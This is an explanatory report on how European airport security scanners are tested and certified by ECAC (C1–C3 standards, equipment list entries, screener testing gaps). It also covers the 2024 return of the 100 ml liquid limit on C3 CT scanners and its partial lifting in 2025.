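A manufacturer first sends ECAC a request form. A management group of national authorities usually considers requests in March, June and October, and assigns each machine to a test centre. The group rotates the work among the centres to keep the choice impartial, and also considers how busy they are. ECAC charges €4,880 for a full test of up to three configurations, and the manufacturer pays the test centre separately for the testing.

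The manufacturer's staff teach the centre's staff to operate the machine, then must stay away during the test. The centre begins with a scoping test, a smaller version of the main one, to see whether the machine is good enough to justify the expense of the full test. If it isn't, the manufacturer can withdraw, change the system once and try again, or go ahead anyway to collect data for testing later software. The main statistical test determines whether the machine meets the standard.

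A further, exploratory phase covers things that may matter at an airport but don't affect the result. For body scanners, this includes the observed scanning time and the false-alarm rate. For cabin-baggage scanners, ECAC lists only the belt speed, which the centre copies from the manufacturer's documents and doesn't measure.

Afterwards the centre tells the manufacturer the provisional detection rates and the rate of alarms on harmless items, in person or by telephone. It refers to individual threats by code and gives no figures in writing. The management group then reviews the test report, which needs at least six explicit endorsements. If the machine has met the standard, ECAC sends the report to its member states and the Commission and adds the configuration to the public list. If it has failed, ECAC informs the manufacturer and publishes nothing, so an airport can't tell from the list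 how many attempts a product needed.

A pass has no expiry date. The configuration stays on the list until the standard itself becomes obsolete.

### C1, C2 and C3

The standard that a machine has met determines what passengers must take out of their bags:

| Standard | Laptops and other large electronics | Liquids, aerosols and gels |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Take out | Take out |
| C2 | Leave in | Take out |
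| C3 | Leave in | Leave in |

A C3 machine also counts as a liquid scanner, so an airport doesn't need a separate device for the liquids it covers. In 2024, however, the European Commission limited existing C3 machines to liquid containers of up to 100 ml. Two other standards, C1+ and C2+, appear in the regulation, but no machine on the public list has either.

These are upper limits on what passengers may leave in their bags. An airport with a C3 machine may still ask them to unpack, and a British airport would have to until it had the department's special approval.

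### One entry in the equipment list

The list that ECAC updated on 6 July 2026 runs to 32 pages. One entry for the HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX, a CT scanner made by Smiths Detection, contains the following:

| Field | What the entry gives | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 6040 CTiX and 6040 CTiX Model S | The scanner models covered |
| Detection algorithm | 20-71-00 | The version of the explosive detection software |
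| Auxiliary hardware | Five trays, with part numbers | The trays covered |
| Concept of operations | Document 95596016, containers up to 2 litres | How the airport must use the machine |
| Standard | C3 | Electronics and liquids may stay in the bag |
| Notification | 25 July 2025, changed 4 August 2025 | When ECAC announced the result and a later change that doesn't affect detection |

Manufacturers must write a concept of operations for every machine, and under EU law both the test centre and the airport must follow it. In this entry, it includes the limit of two litres per container. The result is based on outside tests that ECAC recognised as an exception in 2025.

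An entry from February 2021 covers the same two scanner models and the same five trays, also at C3, but with an older algorithm, 20-50-00, and a liquid limit of 100 ml. Two lanes with identical scanners and trays could therefore look the same to a passenger, though only one could accept a large bottle of water in a bag.

### Why new software needs a new clearance

A new version of the detection software can detect one explosive better and another worse, or raise more false alarms, so a pass for the old version is poor evidence about the new one. Under the European Commission's rules, airports must install the hardware and software versions recorded for the stamped machine.

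New software doesn't always need a new full test. If the hardware and the test method are unchanged, the test centre can run the software on the raw data from an earlier full test, which ECAC calls a simulator re-test. This is cheaper and repeats the test exactly. But if a manufacturer tries many versions on the same data, one may pass partly because it suits those scans by chance. The re-test also can't measure how the software handles items that passengers have started to carry since the centre collected the data.

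Some changes need only a review. New batteries, a new computer or a software feature unrelated to detection can be handled as a configuration change.

Detection software changes often. The Analogic ConneCT has 11 entries on the July list, covering ten software versions that ECAC announced between September 2017 and February 2021. Some of these versions are for different trays. On one day in 2019, ECAC announced version 9.17.01 for one make of tray and 9.17.02 for two others. The tray presumably matters because it passes through the X-ray beam with the bag. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process of security equipment developments* (2022) mentions a protocol for establishing that trays are equivalent, which should save some testing.

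The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) requires an acceptance test of each machine at the airport, followed by routine tests often enough to reveal a fault or a loss of detection reasonably quickly. These tests show whether an individual machine still works as it should.

### Standards for automated detection of weapons

SeeTrue and Smiths have so far passed only the first of the three European standards for APIDS, and no other developer has passed any. SeeTrue doesn't make scanners, so it needed the scanner manufacturer's consent and support to be tested. ECAC's list, updated on 28 July 2026, now includes two versions of the Smiths software.

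Under the European Commission's rules, an APIDS doesn't change what passengers may leave in their bags. If an airport adds one to a C1 scanner, passengers must still take out their laptops.

### Whether any test includes the screener

European authorities and airports check machines and screeners in several ways, but few of the checks involve both:

| Check | Includes the machine's alarms | Includes the screener's decision |
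|---|---|---|
| ECAC laboratory test | Yes | No |
| Acceptance and routine tests | Yes | Not required |
| Image interpretation test | Not specified | Yes |
| Threat image projection | Depends on the system | Yes |
| Covert test | Yes | Yes |

The equipment rules don't require a joint test of a machine and a person. The closest requirement applies when an airport combines several pieces of security equipment, each of which must meet its standard both alone and "combined as a system". This would cover an APIDS working with an explosive detection system.

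The Commission sets requirements for the quality of the images screeners see, and in February 2026 ECAC (2026) reported progress on new requirements for three-dimensional images. Image quality is worth testing because a screener can't judge an alarm well from a poor image, but the test doesn't show whether screeners uphold the alarm.

Screener certification would be a natural place to test how screeners respond to the machine's alarms. Since January 2026, new screeners have had to pass a theory test or interview, a practical test and a standardised image interpretation test. They must renew their certification at least every three years. The European Commission requires test images of varying difficulty that cover every relevant category of prohibited item, but doesn't specify whether any should show alarms. A national authority could therefore use only images without alarms, and certify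 screeners who dismiss half of the correct alarms at work.

The practical test must cover the skills needed for the job, which for some screeners include resolving alarms. When screeners renew their certification, the authority can choose between a practical test and an evaluation of their performance at work. Before 2026, the evaluation was compulsory for those who operated X-ray equipment. Either the test or the evaluation could reveal a screener who dismisses too many alarms, but the published rules set no minimum hit rate for screener and machine together.

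The public rules for TIP have a similar gap, because they don't settle whether the detection software should mark the projected threats. They do require the system to record each screener's responses and give feedback on hits, misses and false alarms. An airport can also use TIP as recurrent training if the library has at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles. In Britain, the Department for Transport defines and controls the image libraries, according to its *Aviation security screening approved equipment list* (2013). The department could therefore at least make the treatment of alarms consistent.

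Covert tests measure how well screeners and detection software perform together, but they are used to check whether an airport is screening properly, and neither the EU Stamp nor ECAC's evaluation depends on the results. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had about 300 covert tests a year, too few to assess each new software version before the next one arrives.

The European system therefore seems to have no separate certificate for the joint performance of screener and machine. The confidential rules might require one, but neither ECAC's description of its tests nor the results it gives manufacturers suggests that they do.

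### What the machine's result can guarantee

A machine's certificate does not depend on whether airports search every bag that triggers an alarm or let screeners decide, but that rule can affect how many bombs are sent to search. In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, which used a simulated machine, searching every bag with an alarm would have roughly doubled the share of bombs sent to search when the bag contained electronics.

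Where EU law requires further screening after every explosive alarm, the proportion of explosives sent to search is at least the machine's detection rate, at least for bags and explosives like those in the laboratory. This minimum does not apply where screeners may clear alarms, as they still may on some older scanners and for all APIDS alarms. A weapon detector could therefore pass with a high detection rate and still add little to the number of weapons found if screeners dismissed its alarms.

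### The American system

In the United States, TSA certifies the equipment, employs the officers who use it and covertly tests those officers. In Europe, different organisations usually do these jobs. TSA is therefore well placed to measure officers and machines together before it buys a machine in large numbers, but it doesn't appear to publish a standard for their combined performance.

TSA joined ECAC's process in June 2025, and the American Transportation Security Laboratory is one of the seven test centres. This should reduce duplicate testing of machines, but it doesn't add any testing of screeners.

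### Testing the machine alone

Laboratories have good reasons to test scanners without screeners. A scanner should get the same result in Spain as in the Netherlands, and it will if it runs the same software on the same data. But screeners get tired, remember images and differ in training. If a scanner failed a test that included screeners, the manufacturer could reasonably blame them, and a state with better-trained staff could reasonably ignore the result.

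Secrecy is another reason. The test centre does not tell even the manufacturer the names of the threats, and showing the threats to a large panel of screeners would make them harder to keep secret.

Joint tests would also require many test sessions. If each of the ConneCT's 11 entries had required as many screeners as the 2022 experiment, that one scanner would have needed more than a thousand sessions. Test centres are already short of capacity, a problem ECAC discussed with manufacturers in October 2025 (ECAC, 2025). In February 2026 the European Commission postponed a deadline for upgrading trace detectors by at least 12 months because the laboratories hadn't finished testing the new software.

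The main objection is that manufacturers will design for the test. If only the machine's results count, they have little reason to make its alarms easier for screeners to judge. They may also choose a setting that passes easily but raises so many false alarms that screeners stop trusting the machine. In the 2020 experiment by Hügli and colleagues, screeners upheld a much smaller share of alarms from one machine than from another, although the two had almost the same d′. A certificate could leave out this difference.

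Most of the practical objections apply to a joint test of machine and screeners for every software version, which isn't necessary. An authority could run the test when it approves a new type of display or a new procedure for resolving alarms. Test centres already reuse raw data from full tests, and they could turn some of it into images with the machine's actual alarms. To protect the confidential threats, they could scan others of similar difficulty. A few dozen screeners would be enough to tell a joint hit rate of 40% from one of 80%. Authorities could use the result to decide whether screeners should be allowed to clear that machine's alarms, without making it a condition for the machine to pass.

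## Why liquid limits returned on certified scanners in 2024

In 2024, British and European authorities brought back the 100 ml limit on liquids at airports whose scanners had been approved for larger containers, because they had begun to doubt the machines. The scanners had already met C3, the European standard under which passengers can leave liquids and electronics in their bags.

### From the 2006 plot to C3 scanners

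After the authorities foiled a plot against flights from Britain to North America in August 2006, governments around the world limited liquids, aerosols and gels. Passengers could take containers of up to 100 ml into the cabin, and these generally had to fit in a clear one-litre bag. *Strengthening Aviation Security Equipment Testing and Certification Processes*, a 2025 paper by Airports Council International for ICAO, says governments meant the limits to be temporary but kept them until better detection equipment became widespread.

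ACI EUROPE, the association of European airports, wrote in *Changes to EU regulation restrict the use of new generation baggage scanners* (2024) that C3 scanners had let passengers carry liquids "without any restriction". It reported that airports in Germany, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, the Netherlands and Sweden were using the scanners by July 2024.

The BBC's *Warning as carry-on rules revised at 6 airports* reported that six regional airports in Britain had installed CT scanners and scrapped the limit. The limit was due to expire across the country in June 2024, but many other airports still lacked the scanners, according to NBAA (2024), an American business-aviation association. Those airports had kept the limit.

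### The three restrictions of 2024

The first restriction came on 23 April 2024, when the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1177* (2024) suspended the EU Stamp of one configuration of Smiths Detection's HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX, the one with detection algorithm 20-50-00. Airports that already had this configuration could keep using it, but only for liquids in containers of up to 330 ml. ECAC's list dates that algorithm version to February 2021, so the suspension came more than three years after it had passed testing.

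Britain followed on 7 June, when the Department for Transport's *DfT statement on airport liquid restrictions* (2024) announced that the 100 ml limit would return two days later at Newcastle, Leeds Bradford, London City, Aberdeen, Southend and Teesside. These airports handle about 6% of British air passengers.

The third restriction covered every make of C3 scanner. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024), adopted on 29 July, limited C3 machines stamped before August 2024 to screening containers of up to 100 ml. The limit applied from 1 September in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. On the same day, the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2109* (2024) restored the stamp of the scanner suspended in April, because the new limit covered that scanner too. Its limit had previously been 330 ml.

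Passengers kept some of the benefits of C3. Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency said that people using the new scanners could still leave their laptops packed and carry any number of 100 ml containers, even if the total exceeded a litre. Only some lanes at Riga had the new scanners, so nothing changed for most passengers.

### What the authorities explained and what they withheld

The British department said it was making "further improvements" to the new checkpoints, and called the change routine and unrelated to any specific threat. The European Commission also denied that there was a new threat. In a statement quoted in Business Travel News Europe's *EU airports told to restore 100ml hand luggage rule*, it blamed "a temporary technical issue" and said it had acted in line with international partners.

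The April decision states that one configuration did not meet the required performance for liquids. The July regulation states only that existing C3 configurations "need to be revised in order to improve their performance", and cites technical information validated by ECAC's member states and laboratories. Nearly two years later, the European Commission's *2024 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026) added that the regulation had called for better detection algorithms.

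None of these documents includes a detection rate or an account of how the problem was discovered. They also omit why 330 ml was acceptable in April but not in September, and whether each manufacturer's scanner had failed a separate test. Most of this should stay secret because the details could help an attacker. That reason applies much less to the expected length of the restriction, which airports needed to plan their staffing.

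Press reports went further than the official texts. Euronews (2024) wrote that the Commission had sent ECAC a technical report in May, according to which the scanners' software could not guarantee reliability for containers above 330 ml. The figure matches the earlier April decision, but that decision concerned one configuration, so the match does not show that every C3 scanner had the same problem at the same volume.

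The timing suggests the Commission did not regard the matter as an emergency. It gave airports a month to prepare and let them keep using the Smiths scanner in the meantime for containers more than three times the coming limit.

### The airports' objections

ACI EUROPE accepted the restriction but complained that it "heavily penalised" airports that had bought the scanners early. A C3 scanner cost on average eight times as much as the conventional X-ray machine it replaced, and four times as much to maintain. The airports had bought them in good faith, because the EU had approved them without a liquid limit. They now expected to have slower checkpoints and need more staff.

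The association said that the restriction erased the scanners' main benefit. Passengers did lose the ability to carry larger containers, but they could still leave their electronics packed and, as the Latvian agency's account implies, their small bottles too. Airports Council International put the cost of Britain's CT programme at over 5 billion US dollars, all paid by airports. That figure does not measure the cost of the reversal, because most British passengers used airports that had not yet dropped the limit.

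ACI EUROPE also regretted that there was "no timeline and no process" for lifting the limit. The regulation indeed gives no dates, but it does describe a process. Manufacturers were to revise their configurations and have them tested, and the Commission could lift the limit for those that passed. To save time, it could also grant the stamp to equipment that a member state had approved nationally.

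The broader objection was that airports could no longer trust EU certification. The airports' better argument for this is that three years passed before anyone acted, and they kept buying scanners during that time because the scanners were approved. The decision to act is a weaker argument, since a system that ignored evidence of a shortfall would deserve less trust. Bielby (2025) reported in *ACI Europe president calls for new EU testing and certification system* that in January 2025 the association's president, Armando Brunini, who also runs Milan's airports, called for the EU to develop its own integrated system of testing and certification.

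### How the limit was lifted

The regulation's limit applies to equipment that received the stamp before August 2024. A revised configuration with a new stamp falls outside it, so the Commission could allow larger bottles again without repealing the regulation. The remaining obstacle was the lack of an accepted test result for larger volumes.

ECAC normally relies on tests that it coordinates itself. For this case, one of its management groups endorsed an "Exceptional Procedure" for recognising outside test methods and results for C3 at higher volumes. ECAC set out the steps in a letter to Smiths Detection, and other sources supply the British and EU approvals:

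| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 March | ECAC's group endorses the exceptional procedure |
| 24 April | Britain adds the HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX to its list of approved C3 scanners |
| 25 June | Smiths asks ECAC to recognise the test results |
| 18 July | Britain submits the test reports on behalf of six states |
| 25 July | ECAC tells Smiths that its scanner can screen containers of up to two litres |
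| 29 July | The European Commission authorises the scanners |

The six states were France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Britain and the United States. They are presumably the same six that, according to Airports Council International, had formed a group to align their test methods. The Department for Transport gives the date of the British approval, and Agence Europe's *Around 700 scanners in use or being installed at EU airports* (2025) gives the date of the Commission's decision.

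ACI EUROPE welcomed the change in *Europe’s airports issue stark warning, calling for urgent EU leadership* (2025) but blamed inefficient European coordination for the three-month gap between British and EU approval. The dates only partly support this. Two of the three months passed before Smiths made its request, and ECAC reached its decision a week after receiving the reports. But Smiths may have had to wait for the reports or the new procedure, in which case the criticism would still be fair.

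ECAC's approval covers only scanners with the newer algorithm, 20-71-00. Scanners of the same model with the older software gained nothing, as the limits for the two versions in the EU show:

| Period | Algorithm 20-50-00 | Algorithm 20-71-00 |
|---|---|---|
| Until 25 April 2024 | No general limit | Not yet approved |
| 26 April to 31 August 2024 | 330 ml | Not yet approved |
| 1 September 2024 to July 2025 | 100 ml | Not yet approved |
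| Since the end of July 2025 | 100 ml | 2 litres |

A C3 certificate is therefore limited to containers of a stated volume as well as to a particular configuration.

### Where passengers can take larger containers

The Commission said in July 2025 that about 700 C3 scanners were in use or being installed at airports in 21 EU countries. Not all of them could accept two litres, since ACI EUROPE said the change applied only to Smiths equipment. Airports with other makes had to keep the 100 ml limit and did not know when the EU would test their machines. Airports with an approved scanner could choose whether to lift the limit, according to TravelMole's *EU reversal of 100ml liquid limit at airport's security screening generates confusion*.

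An airport that wanted to accept larger bottles in summer 2025 therefore had only one supplier. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026) lists dependence on one or a few manufacturers among the top risks for detection equipment, though it doesn't connect this with the liquid limits.

Other airports have followed slowly. Shannon, in Ireland, began accepting containers of up to two litres on 7 September 2026, two years after the EU restriction took effect. *Shannon airport allows containers up to two litres* (Corry, 2026) reports that the airport had upgraded scanners it installed in 2021, and *Hand luggage rules and 100ml liquid limit lifted at Shannon* (Flynn, 2026) mentions a further investment in the technology. Warsaw's Chopin Airport followed on 30 November, and Naples has also changed its rules, according to *До 2 літрів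 замість 100 мілілітрів*, from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал.

In Britain, some airports now allow liquids of up to two litres and others don't. In *5 surprising airport security mistakes slowing you down at new scanners*, an August 2026 article for the consumer magazine Which?, Pasola warns travellers to check the rules at EU airports before flying home. Pasola also found that an insulated water bottle tended to attract security staff's attention, and now empties it and puts it in the tray. This is one traveller's experience, but it suggests that letting passengers leave bottles in their bags can mean that some bags are unpacked later, at the search table.

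The United States took part in the tests behind the European approval but doesn't seem to have raised its own limit, which in 2024 was about three ounces, or just under 100 ml, per container. Berg (2026) reports in *TSA's New Security Scanners Could Mean Stricter Carry-On Size Limits* that travellers can keep their liquids packed at American CT scanners, but this is separate from the limit on container size.

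### Why screeners could not fill the gap

In response to doubts about the scanners, the authorities again limited the size of the liquid containers that passengers could carry. They could have kept allowing larger bottles and told screeners to examine them more carefully, but this would probably have achieved little. Liquids are probably at least as hard to judge by eye as bare explosives, though the Swiss experiments did not test them. Forbidding screeners to overrule alarms would not have helped either with material that the machine failed to mark.

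A size limit is much easier to enforce than the alternative of searching every bag that contains a large bottle. Passengers can read the volume on the label, and screeners can see a large bottle in the image. In the earlier queue example, one person doing two-minute searches can handle 30 of the 300 bags that pass through the lane each hour. If one passenger in ten carried a large bottle, those searches would take up all of that person's time.

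Screeners at European checkpoints were already inspecting every cabin-bag image when the liquid limits returned in 2024. The authorities evidently did not think this made up for the certified scanners' shortfall with liquids, so the case is a weak argument for having a person inspect every bag.
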